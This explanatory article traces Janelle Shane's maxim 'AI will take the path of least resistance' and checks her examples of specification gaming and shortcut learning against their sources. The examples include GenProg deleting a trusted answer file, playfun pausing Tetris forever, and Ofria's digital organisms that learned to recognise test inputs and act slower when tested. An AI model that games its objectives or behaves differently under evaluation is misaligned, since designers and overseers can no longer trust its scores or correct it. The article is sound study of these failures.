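# Janelle Shane's maxim that "AI will take the path of least resistance"

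## The maxim and the stories behind it, 2016–2018

"AI will take the path of least resistance" is a maxim about machine learning by Janelle Shane, an optics researcher and science writer. It is the last of five principles in her 2019 book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, a list that Outlook Business reprinted. It means that a learning system will settle on whatever easy route satisfies its goal as stated, whether or not people had that route in mind. For example, a simulated robot that must travel fast grows tall and falls over, and a program that must output numbers in sorted order outputs none. Shane had worked out most of the idea by April 2018, mainly from stories other researchers told about their own experiments.

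She had come to the field through stories of this kind. As an undergraduate at Michigan State University she heard a lecture on evolutionary algorithms by Erik Goodman, and in New Atlas' *The wonderful weirdness of neural nets* she said that anyone who went back to it would recognise "the spirit of my entire outlook on AI". What stayed with her, as she recalled in Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil*, were anecdotes about answers that were technically right but not what the scientist had in mind, such as a lens system that worked very well except that one of its lenses was 50 feet thick. She did research with Goodman in her first year, carried the method over to work on laser pulses, and went on to a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in electrical engineering. Her day job involves computer-controlled holograms for studying the brain. She has written the blog AI Weirdness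 since 2016, according to Physics World (2020), and made its name with the recipes, paint colours and ice-cream flavours that small neural networks produce. (A neural network is a program of many simple connected units; training adjusts the strength of the connections.)

### A goal instead of instructions

In ordinary programming, a person writes out the steps. A simple sorting program, for example, compares two neighbouring numbers, swaps them if the larger comes first, and repeats until no swap remains. In machine learning, the person supplies a goal, together with data or a chance to make trials, and the program finds its own method by trial and error. The goal has to be expressed as a score, called the objective, which training pushes up and which stands in for what the designers want. Someone who wants a robot that walks might choose the distance it covers before it falls. Shane's maxim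 concerns cases where a program can score well without doing what its designers want, such as a robot that covers distance without walking.

Most of her early examples involve evolutionary algorithms, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares to animal breeding. The computer starts with a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a "fitness function" (the field's name for the objective), copies the best scorers with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats the process. The score alone determines which designs are copied, and nothing in the loop checks them against what the researcher meant.

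Shane's maxim covers both specification gaming and shortcut learning. Specification gaming means scoring well on the objective as written while failing to do what the designers intended. Researchers also call it reward hacking when the system learns from rewards or takes a test that gives them, as a game player or a coding agent does. Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. In that case the objective may be sensible, and the problem is that the training data don't distinguish the poor cue from a good one.

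### Sheep in empty fields

Her first well-developed example was a case of shortcut learning. In early March 2018 she gave photographs to Azure, Microsoft's commercial image-labelling service, and published the results on AI Weirdness (2018). Azure tagged sheep in a picture of green countryside, but Shane zoomed in, checked every speck and found no sheep. Azure also tagged sheep in a second picture, taken where she knew there were sheep nearby but out of frame, and she reported that it did this for every landscape of that type.

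A labeller that reported sheep everywhere would make the same mistake, so Shane also tried pictures of real sheep in odd places. It labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms or on a leash as dogs, sheep with orange paint on them as flowers, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes. This amounted to an informal out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data and can therefore expose a shortcut. Shane explained the errors as pattern matching, in which the network labels fur-like texture plus a lot of green as "sheep" and fur plus kitchen shapes as "cat".

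The errors in both directions fit that explanation well, but it is still an inference from a handful of pictures, with no count of hits and misses and no examination of Microsoft's training data. Shane's summary also became simpler within six weeks. By mid-April she was describing an algorithm that was "supposed to recognize sheep but learned to recognize grass instead". Azure was a general-purpose labeller, and by her own account it easily found real sheep in fields.

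### Five stories from April 2018

That summary opens her post of 13 April 2018 on AI Weirdness, which states the maxim in close to its final wording. She wrote that programmers have to make sure their algorithms solve the intended problem, because if there is an easier route to a solution, "machine learning will likely find it". Her later book dropped the "likely". She ended the post by noting, half in jest, that baking a cake is easier than killing all humans. She took nearly all her cases from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, who similarly write that it is "often functionally simpler" for evolution to exploit a loophole than to achieve the desired outcome. The current version of their paper cites work from 2019, so it is later than the one Shane read, and some differences between her accounts and theirs may come from the earlier wording.

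**The falling tower.** In Shane's version, a simulated robot must travel as fast as possible. Instead of growing legs, it assembles itself into a tall tower and falls over. The story comes from a 1994 experiment by Karl Sims, who evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with their bodies and controllers evolving together. He scored each creature on its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some somersaulting to go farther. Shane describes this accurately but leaves out his remedy, which was to let each body use up the energy of its initial stance before scoring began.

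A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why falling evolves so much sooner than walking. A creature's score is the sideways distance its centre travels in ten seconds, divided by ten. The centre of a rigid tower of height *h* is at *h*/2 and moves sideways by about *h*/2 when the tower topples, which gives a score of about *h*/20 metres per second. The ancestor is a block one metre tall, with a score of 0.05. Suppose that one mutation can double its height, and that walking takes four separate mutations, the first of which stops the block from toppling.

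| Mutations so far | Height of tower | Tower's score | Parts for walking | Walker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | 0.10 | one leg | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 m | 0.20 | two legs | 0.02 |
| 3 | 8 m | 0.40 | two legs with knees | 0.04 |
| 4 | 16 m | 0.80 | knees moving in rhythm | 1.00 |

After four mutations, the walker has the higher score. But the algorithm never reaches that point, because the one-legged creature scores a tenth as much as the two-metre tower, and less than its own ancestor, so it leaves no offspring. If every body has to settle before the clock starts, the towers score zero, the one-legged creature's 0.01 becomes the best score, and evolution towards walking can begin. "Least resistance" here means a route on which each small change immediately raises the score, though the route may not lead to the highest score available.

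The collection includes a real case, not used by Shane, with a similar explanation. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between light sensors and wheels in small two-wheeled robots, expecting a well-known design that steers smoothly towards a lamp. Many of the robots spun their way there instead. Analysis showed that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while only a tiny share had the delicate balance needed for smooth steering. The easily found solution was also the better one, because spinning held up at high motor speeds, tolerated differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

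Shane describes robots whose programmer first measured jumping by the height of the tallest block, and so got very tall robots. The programmer then measured the height of the block that had started lowest, and got a robot that kicked a long thin leg into the air, in "a sort of robot can-can". According to Lehman and colleagues, the first measure was the highest point that the creature's centre of gravity reached, and most of the creatures it produced did jump. They were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. A motionless tower won only "occasionally". The second measure produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up and over, for a score nearly ten times higher without any jump. Shane's can-can is therefore another fall, and she leaves out the detail that matters most for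 the maxim, that the shortcut was the exception under the first measure.

**The list sorter.** According to Shane, an algorithm that had to sort a list of numbers learned to delete the list, "so that it was no longer technically unsorted". The system was GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs rather than learning to sort. It evolves changes to a program's code and scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. Weimer (2013) told fellow specialists in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair was to always output the empty set, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The variant did not delete any data.

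The next item in Shane's post, about "another algorithm" that found the stored answers and deleted them, also describes GenProg. The tests compared a program's output file with a file of trusted answers, and one variant deleted the trusted file and output nothing. The faulty test then gave full marks to that variant and all its rivals. Weimer drew a practical lesson, which Shane's version omits, from an early trial with a small web server. With five tests, GenProg "fixed" a security hole by removing the whole feature that contained it, but it produced a good repair after a sixth test was added.

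**The aircraft landing.** In what Shane calls one of the more chilling examples, an algorithm had to land a plane on an aircraft carrier with minimum force, and it found that a huge force would overflow the program's memory and register as a tiny one. As she puts it, "The pilot would die but, hey, perfect score." In the actual experiment, the task was to evolve software that controls the brakes on an arresting cable, so as to stop the aircraft quickly and safely. Robert Feldt expected a long search but got near-perfect scores almost at once, which made him suspicious of the simulator. The overflow was in a calculation rather than in the memory. A number too large to store rolled over to zero, as a five-digit counter passes from 99,999 to 0, and the simulator then sometimes recorded no force on the plane. Feldt (1998) wanted to produce many different versions of one control program, in the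 hope that they would not all fail together, rather than to study loopholes. The bug interrupted this work, but he went on to test eighty versions on 10,000 cases. It also gave him the idea of using evolution to find faults in software.

Shane writes that in 1997 some programmers set their algorithms to play tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinitely large board. One programmer let an algorithm evolve, and it began winning all its games by placing its move so far away that the opponent's computer ran out of memory and crashed. The game was five in a row, played for a class project in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin, and Lehman and colleagues report "a lot of wins", not all. They explain that the entry was a neural network whose designer had chosen an exponential encoding for the coordinates so that it could name squares across a wide range. This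 also made absurdly distant squares easy to reach. With a plainer encoding, the same search might never have found them, so how easy a route is depends partly on choices that designers make for other reasons.

### What a collection of surprises can show

Shane's retellings are accurate on the main point. In all five cases, a candidate scored well without doing what the researcher wanted, and the accounts come from the people involved. She did misremember some details, such as the thickness of an evolved lens, which she gave as 50 feet and the collection by Lehman and colleagues gives as more than 20 metres (over 65 feet). Researchers had for years passed such stories on by word of mouth, which Lehman and colleagues describe as prone to error and loss. To record them, the organisers of the collection sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published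 32, with the contributors as co-authors.

They sorted the 32 into four categories: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging, results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and convergence with biology. The tower, the jumpers and the sorter belong to the first category, and the aircraft and the tic-tac-toe player belong to the second. All the loopholes are in these two categories, and the other two include results that fit the maxim less well. In one experiment, Richard Lenski and colleagues watched digital organisms evolve the most complex logical function that their environment rewarded. About half of the populations evolved it, several of them through mutations that were harmful when they arose. In two cases, a mutation in the successful lineage cut fitness by half.

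Shane's examples went through three rounds of selection before they reached her readers. Researchers submitted results that had surprised them, the organisers kept about a third, and Shane picked her favourites. Nobody asked for ordinary results, such as a robot learning to walk. Ninety stories could come from a thousand experiments or a million, so they do not show how often AI finds loopholes. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and they may well be right given how many laboratories contributed, but they had not measured it, so they suggest a survey of practitioners as future work. Shane told New Atlas that AI will discover the falling tower "over and over again", but this material does not support that claim about frequency.

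Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, systematically re-examined the repairs that researchers had reported for GenProg and two similar tools. Because of errors in the testing set-up, most did not produce correct outputs even on the tests meant to validate them. The overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality, so the empty list was close to typical for these tools. GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), concede in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that a wrong program can always pass its tests, because tests specify only part of what a program should do. But they argue that the damage depends on how the program is used. When they replayed past traffic to a web server after a repair that had disabled a minor function, the share of responses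 that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

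## The 2019 book and talk and their examples

Shane's book came out in November 2019. In the extract that Outlook Business printed, the first of her "Five Principles of AI Weirdness" is that the danger of AI "is not that it's too smart but that it's not ...". The second is that AI "has the approximate brainpower of a worm", and the third is that it "does not really understand the problem you want it to solve". The fourth is that AI nonetheless "will do exactly what you tell it to", or at least try its best. The fifth is "And AI will take the path of least resistance."

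The words "But" and "And" link the last three principles into one argument. A system that doesn't understand the purpose of a task has only the stated goal to follow. There are many ways to meet that goal, and the system settles on one that training reaches easily. In Shane's examples, a system that takes the easy way is still doing exactly as told, because the instructions allow it. The worm comparison in the second principle refers to the number of neurons. Shane writes in *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* that the networks behind much of the book's generated text have about as many artificial neurons as a worm has real ones, and that a real human neuron does far more than an artificial one.

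The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence still has a long way to go*, a review of the book, gives the fifth principle as "AIs take the path of least resistance to their programmed goal". The reviewer added the last four words, which are not in the printed list. The addition is fair, since a path can only be easy or hard relative to some goal.

Her TED talk of the same year, transcribed on Amara as *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, lasts about ten minutes and makes the same argument as the book, with some of the same examples. An example fits the maxim if training found an easier way for the system to score well than the one its designers intended. Some of her most serious examples are doubtful by that standard.

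### Loopholes in the objective

The Tetris player that pauses for ever is a real program called playfun, but its goal differed from the one in the usual retelling. In Next Big Idea Club's guide to the book, somebody tells an AI to do whatever is necessary not to lose, and it pauses the game for good when it is about to lose. Playfun had no such instruction. It was designed to play a range of old Nintendo games. Its programmer played each game briefly and recorded the console's memory. A companion program picked out numbers in memory that tended to rise during play, and playfun searched for button presses that would make them rise further. In Tetris the score goes up a little whenever a piece lands, which probably explains why playfun dropped its pieces quickly and stacked them worse than chance would. It never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused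 the game and never resumed.

The same trick worked well in Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles. There, playfun paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until one of its randomly generated continuations looked good, then resumed and killed three monsters. The programmer suspected that pausing counted as slight progress because a number that tracked the music kept rising.

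The story of Shane's sleeping programs has also changed in retelling. In The Christian Science Monitor's summary, an algorithm had to write programs that would do basic tasks with minimal power, and it wrote programs that never woke up. Lehman and colleagues trace the story to GenProg, the repair tool that also emptied the list. Its researchers had capped processor time to stop faulty variants from running forever, not to save power. A sleeping program does no computation, so one that never woke up never reached the cap.

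Both cases fit the maxim well, but another example on the book club's list may not be a loophole. A Twitter user reported training an AI to maximise profit from betting on horse races, and said it learned to place no bets. If the bookmaker's margin makes every available bet lose money on average, not betting is the correct strategy as well as the easy one.

Shane applies the same reasoning to the systems that recommend posts and videos on Facebook and YouTube. She says in the talk that these systems are meant to increase clicks and views, and that one way they have found to do this is to recommend conspiracy theories or bigotry. She does not measure how often this happens. The example is also less clear than the Tetris one, because the companies did want more views, even if they did not want to get them this way.

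### Misleading cues in the data

In the book's first chapter, Shane describes a Stanford University team that trained an AI to tell skin cancer from healthy skin and found that it had built "a ruler detector instead". Many of the tumours in the training photographs lay next to a ruler, for scale. She told Gizmodo that the researchers discovered this by checking which part of the image the algorithm was using.

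The word "instead" overstates the problem. Only "many" of the tumours had rulers beside them, so a program that detected only rulers would have missed the rest. The Stanford researchers wrote only that their algorithm appeared more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. That is still shortcut learning, and it could do harm in a clinic where doctors measure every mole, but it doesn't mean the classifier had learned nothing about skin.

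In the talk, Shane says that researchers trained an AI to identify tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, and then checked which part of the picture it was using. It highlighted human fingers, because in many of the training pictures somebody was holding the fish up as a trophy. The highlighting shows that the fingers contributed to the answer, but not how well the system would identify a tench in the water. Shane reports no test of that kind for tench, though she did informally test pictures of sheep in odd places.

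The book also repeats a much older story, in which an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs and the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s, and concludes that the event probably never happened. In some versions the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, in others tanks from empty forest, and the cue is the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early research, although the researchers had built their data set to avoid the problem. The essay also corrects a similar story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. That network existed, but its makers deliberately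 trained it badly to see whether people could spot the fault.

The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes a documented case that could replace the tanks example. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were evolving small networks that had to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reshuffled the edible and poisonous objects every generation so that evolution could not build in the answers. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experiment always presented food and poison in alternation, so a network could alternate between eating and refusing without looking at the object. Randomising the order solved the problem. This case is better documented than Shane's account of the tench because the researchers identified the cue, explained how the networks used it and removed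 it.

### Copied and amplified bias

One of the talk's most serious examples came from an October 2018 Reuters investigation, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). It reported that a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. According to extracts reprinted by Super Punch (2018), the tool penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Reuters relied on people familiar with the project and gave no figures for the size of these effects.

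Shane's account of the training data differs slightly from the press reports. She says Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired. Mobile Marketing Magazine (2018) says the tool learned from résumés submitted to the company over ten years, which would include those of people it turned down. Shane also says Amazon gave up on the tool when it discovered the discrimination. But the company had noticed the problem by 2015 and tried to correct it. According to the Reuters text in Arab News (2018), the tool was returning results "almost at random" when Amazon shut the project down.

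The book gives two explanations for this kind of bias, and only the first is a case of least resistance. Shane calls a preference for white men a "convenient shortcut" for a hiring program, since it is much easier than weighing a candidate's choice of words. Later on the same page, she writes that if the goal is to imitate people who make flawed decisions, perfect success means copying the flaws as well. Under this second explanation, a sorter that examined every résumé carefully and predicted the managers' past choices perfectly would be exactly as biased as the managers. Goodman takes a similar view in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, arguing that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce.

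The verbs look more like a shortcut, because the word "executed" is weak evidence of whether someone can write software. Shane's hypothetical about video interviews is an even clearer example. If a company filmed all its successful candidates with one camera, a program could read the camera's details from the video file and select everyone filmed with it. But faithful imitation explains the main finding about women at least as well as a shortcut does.

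The kitchen example is stronger evidence for the maxim, because the system exaggerated an imbalance in its data. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the kind of person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training set, but the model labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of new ones. According to Derek Sivers's notes on the book, Shane's explanation was that the AI had decided it could be more accurate "by assuming that any human in the kitchen was a woman". Taken literally, this overstates the result, since the model still labelled some cooks as men.

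A weaker version of her explanation works. Suppose a model cannot tell from a picture whether the cook is a man or a woman. If it guesses "woman" every time, it will be right 67% of the time. If it guesses "man" for a third of the pictures, to match the training data, it will be right only about 56% of the time (0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33). Guessing the majority is therefore more accurate when the picture is unclear. A model that recognised the cook correctly in half the pictures and guessed "woman" in the other half would label the cook a man in about 16.5% of them, rather than 33%. These assumptions are illustrative, since Zhao and colleagues did not break down the errors in this way, but they show how favouring accuracy can make a stereotype stronger than it was in the data.

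Cooking was an extreme case, with an amplification of 17 percentage points against an average of five across 212 activities. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The researchers then required the share of men in each activity to stay close to its share in the training set. Their method made predictions for all the pictures, adjusted the scores for "man" and "woman" wherever the shares were too far off, and predicted again, for up to a hundred rounds. This cut the average amplification by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the extra stereotyping had improved the model's accuracy very little. For cooking, the share of men rose only to 20%. Even complete success would only have restored the 33% in the training pictures, regardless of how well those pictures represented real kitchens.

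### The Tesla crash

In her talk, Shane gets the location of a fatal 2016 crash wrong. She says that a driver used Tesla's Autopilot on "city streets" instead of the highway it was meant for, and that the car failed to brake when a truck drove out in front of it. The crash happened on a divided highway with crossings near Williston, Florida, as a truck was turning left across the car's path. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a vehicle crossing in front of the car.

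Shane suggests that the AI had learned to recognise trucks from behind, as a driver sees them on a highway, and mistook the side of this one for a road sign. She hedges this twice with "it looks like". The Christian Science Monitor dropped the hedge and repeated the detail about the city street. Even if she is right about the cause, the maxim adds little. If the system had only seen trucks from behind, nobody had given it the harder task of recognising them from the side, so it had not avoided that task in favour of an easier one.

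Next Big Idea Club's guide gives a better driving example. A self-driving car had trouble when it started across a bridge, because every road in its training data had grass on both sides. The car seems to have been using the grass to find the road, which didn't work where there was no grass.

### The sandwich calculation

In the book's third chapter, Shane explains another kind of shortcut using the example of a magic hole that produces random sandwiches. Ingredients include jam, ice cubes and old socks, and only one sandwich in a thousand is good. Shane wants a neural network to pick out the good ones. She warns that it may reach 99.9% accuracy by calling every sandwich terrible, and so miss all the good ones.

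Her remedy is to filter the training sandwiches until good and bad ones are about equally common. The table compares the lazy rule with a useful sorter that, for illustration, accepts 90% of good sandwiches and 1% of bad ones.

| Rule | Accuracy on what the hole produces | Accuracy on balanced data | Good sandwiches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything bad | 99.9% | 50% | 0% |
| Imperfect sorter | 99.0% | 94.5% | 90% |

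On the hole's own output, the useful sorter is less accurate than one that rejects everything, so training for accuracy would push it back towards rejecting everything. On balanced data, the useful sorter is more accurate. But it still has to work on the hole's real output, where it would save 90 good sandwiches and 999 bad ones out of 100,000. Only about one in twelve of the saved sandwiches would be good, which is better than one in a thousand, but someone should still check them before eating.

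The problem is common outside the parable. Shane mentions a program for detecting solar flares that came close to 100% accuracy by predicting none, and says that similar problems arise with fraudulent logins, departing customers and rare abnormal cells. notstatschat (2019), a statistics blog, gives the example of guessing people's sexuality from their Facebook likes, where calling everyone straight produces the fewest errors. Of all the cases in the book, this problem supports the maxim most directly, because anyone can check the arithmetic without relying on a researcher's memory of an odd result.

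Shane points out that balancing has limits. Equal numbers of good and bad sandwiches do not guarantee enough examples of each kind of good one. Marshmallow, for example, ruins most sandwiches but is delicious with peanut butter. If that combination is rare among the good examples, a network can still do well by rejecting every sandwich that contains marshmallow.

### Shane's remedies

In the talk, Shane presents the whole problem as one of communication, in which people have to learn what AI can do and how to ask for it. The first remedy is to specify the goal more carefully. She says that when the researcher David Ha let an AI design a robot's legs for an obstacle course, he had to set very strict limits on their size, because otherwise it made legs so long that the robot could get to the end by falling over. Such limits work, but it is hard to think of them all beforehand. Lehman and colleagues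 report that GenProg's users eventually closed every loophole the tool had found by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

She recommends balancing rare and common cases in the data and looking for bias before training. Deleting the obvious information is not enough. She told Gizmodo that an algorithm with no data on race can infer it from clues such as postcode and college, and that a company's assurance that it left race out is "the first sign that you have to worry". Amazon's engineers had the same difficulty when they made their tool neutral towards the particular words they had caught, with no guarantee that it would not find others.

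The remaining safeguard is for people to check both the finished system and its output. Shane recommends systematic tests for bias. She thinks a hiring program could be measurably less biased than human managers, but she would assume the bias is still there until a company publishes the figures. In the Gizmodo interview, she expected AI to remain a tool whose output people edit, as when a professional translator corrects a machine's first draft.

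Programs can evolve to evade a test, as Charles Ofria found in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe. He wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so a fast program had a fair chance of appearing slow when tested. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment instead and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

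## How the idea reached general readers

Shane's examples reached the public before her maxim did. On 3 March 2018, about six weeks before her post on easier routes, *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (Lexica, 2018) appeared on MetaFilter, a community discussion site, with a link to her sheep post. It drew 38 comments, and 21 members marked it as a favourite. One reader gave Azure a painting of Jesus holding a lamb and got back "a man talking on a cell phone". Another asked whether the mistakes came from too little variety in the training data or from the type of network. Two readers told versions of the tank story, and a third pointed out that it was probably an urban legend. Readers discussed context and training data rather than badly stated goals.

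Five days later, Shane gave a ten-minute talk at a data conference in San Jose. In the programme entry, *Sprouted clams and stanky bean* (Shane, 2018), she said she would use silly data sets to introduce how algorithms fail.

The largest known audience came through TED. Shane spoke at its Vancouver conference in April 2019, and TED put the video on YouTube on 13 November. Glasp, a site that summarises videos, showed 2.8 million views on a page saved in June 2026, but that figure is second-hand and doesn't show how many people watched to the end. TED's summary of the talk, on Amara, describes the danger as AI doing "exactly what we ask it to do". This is Shane's fourth principle, while the maxim is her fifth. Someone who read only the summary would learn that AI takes goals literally, but not that it settles on the easiest way to meet them.

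The book came out the same month, and on 8 November the radio programme Science Friday discussed it for 20 minutes in *For Better Or Weirder* (2019). The host, Ira Flatow, summed up the book's account of how AI works: "It takes shortcuts. It does literally what we tell it to." Shane replied with a different point, that an AI seems smarter the narrower its problem is. When Flatow brought up an Uber self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian, she again used the fourth principle. The software did not allow for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and it lacked the common sense to question that.

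Shane told VentureBeat that readers would remember stories such as the trophy fish and the deleted list, rather than her "bullet-pointed principles". Her general rule in that interview was never to trust a neural net, and she included trusting one "not to take a speedy shortcut".

### Guides, lessons and the wording of the idea

Next Big Idea Club's guide summarizes Shane's book in eight big ideas, and the maxim is not one of them. The examples of the falling tower and the paused Tetris game appear under the first idea, "AIs don't really know what you want". In the guide's exercises, readers write their own pickup line and knock-knock joke, then finish sentences using only the words their phone suggests. These exercises teach how text prediction works rather than the maxim.

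Teachers have used the talk too. The Inclusive Design Research Centre in Canada lists it as a beginner's resource on how AI is designed. *The danger of AI is weirder than you think by Janelle Shane* (2025), an October post on an education blog, takes the talk's core message to be that AI is not human intelligence.

Shane continued to lecture on the idea in different words. In October 2023 she gave a talk on "sneaky shortcuts" to about 200 people at a Dallas museum, in a series run by the quantitative finance firm G-Research. In the transcript, *The Distinguished Speaker Series with Janelle Shane (Talk and Q&A)* (2023), she lists five kinds of shortcut: solving an easier problem, solving a more general one, memorising the data, looking correct without being correct, and copying humans.

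| Source | Date | Wording | Shane's phrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED's summary, on Amara | 2019 | AI does "exactly what we ask it to do" | No |
| Science Friday | November 2019 | AI "takes shortcuts" | No |
| New Atlas | After the book | "the path of least resistance toward a solution" | Yes |
| Next Big Idea Club's guide | After the book | "more than willing to take the easy way out" | No |
| The Christian Science Monitor | April 2020 | "the path of least resistance to their programmed goal" | Yes |
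| Physics World | August 2020 | "AI's love of shortcuts" | No |
| G-Research | October 2023 | "sneaky shortcuts" | No |

Millions of people may have met Shane's examples, but there is little evidence that they picked up this phrase. The two outlets in the table that used it were writing about her book. The phrase was a common idiom long before 2019, so an uncredited use elsewhere would not show that the writer got it from her.

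### The researchers' vocabulary

Specialists were settling on their own terms for this behavior at the same time. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) appeared on 2 April 2018, eleven days before Shane's post about easier routes. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, merged several lists into one spreadsheet and added a form for anyone to submit cases. To count as specification gaming, a case had to be a clear hack, not just a poor solution. The list grew from about 30 entries to about 60 in two years.

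In April 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explained the term to a wider public in *Specification gaming*, published on the website of the AI company DeepMind. One of their examples is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. They blame such results on the description of the task rather than the learning algorithm, as Shane does in her fourth principle.

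The two accounts differ on how an AI's ability affects the problem. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so stating the task correctly matters more as algorithms improve. Shane's first principle is that the danger of AI is that it's not smart enough, and "least resistance" suggests a simple system taking an easy shortcut. The two views can be reconciled if "easy" means easy for the particular system, since a stronger system can find more routes. But a reader who knows only the maxim might well expect loopholes to disappear as AI gets better.

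DeepMind's article also covers welcome surprises. It places the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. The Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with that move, which helped it beat Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The maxim describes the flipped block well but does little to explain Move 37.

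Shane seems to have known the specialists' concept without adopting their name for it. Derek Sivers's notes on her book record the phrase "reward function hacking". In the Dallas talk she used neither "specification gaming" nor "reward hacking", although she did use other technical terms, such as "class imbalance" and "bias amplification". Her "sneaky shortcuts" are also a broader category. Krakovna's term was meant for faulty objectives, though her list included a few cases of misleading data, while Shane's five kinds include chatbots that repeat their training text or invent plausible citations.

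Some of Shane's work did pass back to researchers. Krakovna's spreadsheet credits her, alongside Lehman and colleagues, as a source for four entries on evolved creatures, including the falling towers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites her blog post of March 2018 (reference 22) for the claim that a network might label a lush hilly landscape with no animals in it as a "herd of grazing sheep". It cites a conference paper on computer vision for the matching claim that networks fail to recognise cows on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues also conclude that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", which is very close to Shane's maxim, but they credit her only with the sheep example.

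A journal article relied on her example, which was informal evidence, though the article states only that such a label "might" occur. In Dallas she described a more controlled test. She took a holiday photograph that an image labeller had correctly tagged with sheep, erased every sheep in Photoshop and submitted it again. The caption and tags did not change.

Writers in 2025 and 2026 use the technical terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites DeepMind's article for its early examples, and a spring 2026 course at the University of Illinois uses the same article to teach reward hacking. New posts were still linking to *Specification gaming examples in AI* in July 2026. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Reward hacking* takes its homework analogy from DeepMind and cites Shane's book for examples.

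Shane still had readers in 2025, when a special edition of Scientific American reprinted the magazine's interview with her, *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*. In it, she said that AI makes the same kinds of mistakes as it did at the beginning. But no one is known to have used the maxim and credited it to her in either year.

### A falling robot at TED

At the 2019 TED conference, Shane tried the tower trick herself. Simone Giertz, known for building hilariously bad robots, ran a workshop in which each team had about an hour to make something that could cross a metre of carpet. Shane described the workshop the following week on AI Weirdness (2019). Each team got four weak motors that could turn 90 degrees, a heavy control board and battery pack, and a counter full of pipe cleaners, foam blocks and popsicle sticks. Her team built a tower with cartoon eyeballs on top and programmed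 the motors to drop it onto the finish line. The rules didn't say that every part of the robot had to get across. Giertz questioned whether this was legal but eventually let them compete.

Shane's tower fell in the first half-second and "missed it by an inch". The winner waddled across on four foam flippers, and half the robots never got past the starting line. New Atlas nonetheless told a tidier story in which the easy route worked, reporting that Shane had borrowed the falling technique and "promptly won". Her own post is the better source, since she wrote it within days and had no reason to invent a defeat.

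An evolutionary algorithm would soon have made up the missing inch, which is about 2.5% of a metre. Falling over is easy for an algorithm partly because it can fail thousands of times first, while Shane's team had only one attempt. Unlike an algorithm, her team also knew what Giertz wanted and decided to do something else.

### Are the systems lazy?

Several retellings describe the machines as if they had decided to avoid work or cheat. New Atlas found it hard not to see human failings in Shane's AIs, "especially laziness", and described the Tetris player as pausing instead of doing the hard work of getting good at the game. Physics World described a simulated robot as "extremely likely to cheat". People also compare AIs to humans without prompting from Shane. One reader of Boing Boing's *A catalog of ingenious cheats developed by machine-learning systems* (2018) said it sounded like teaching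 "lazy yet intelligent children".

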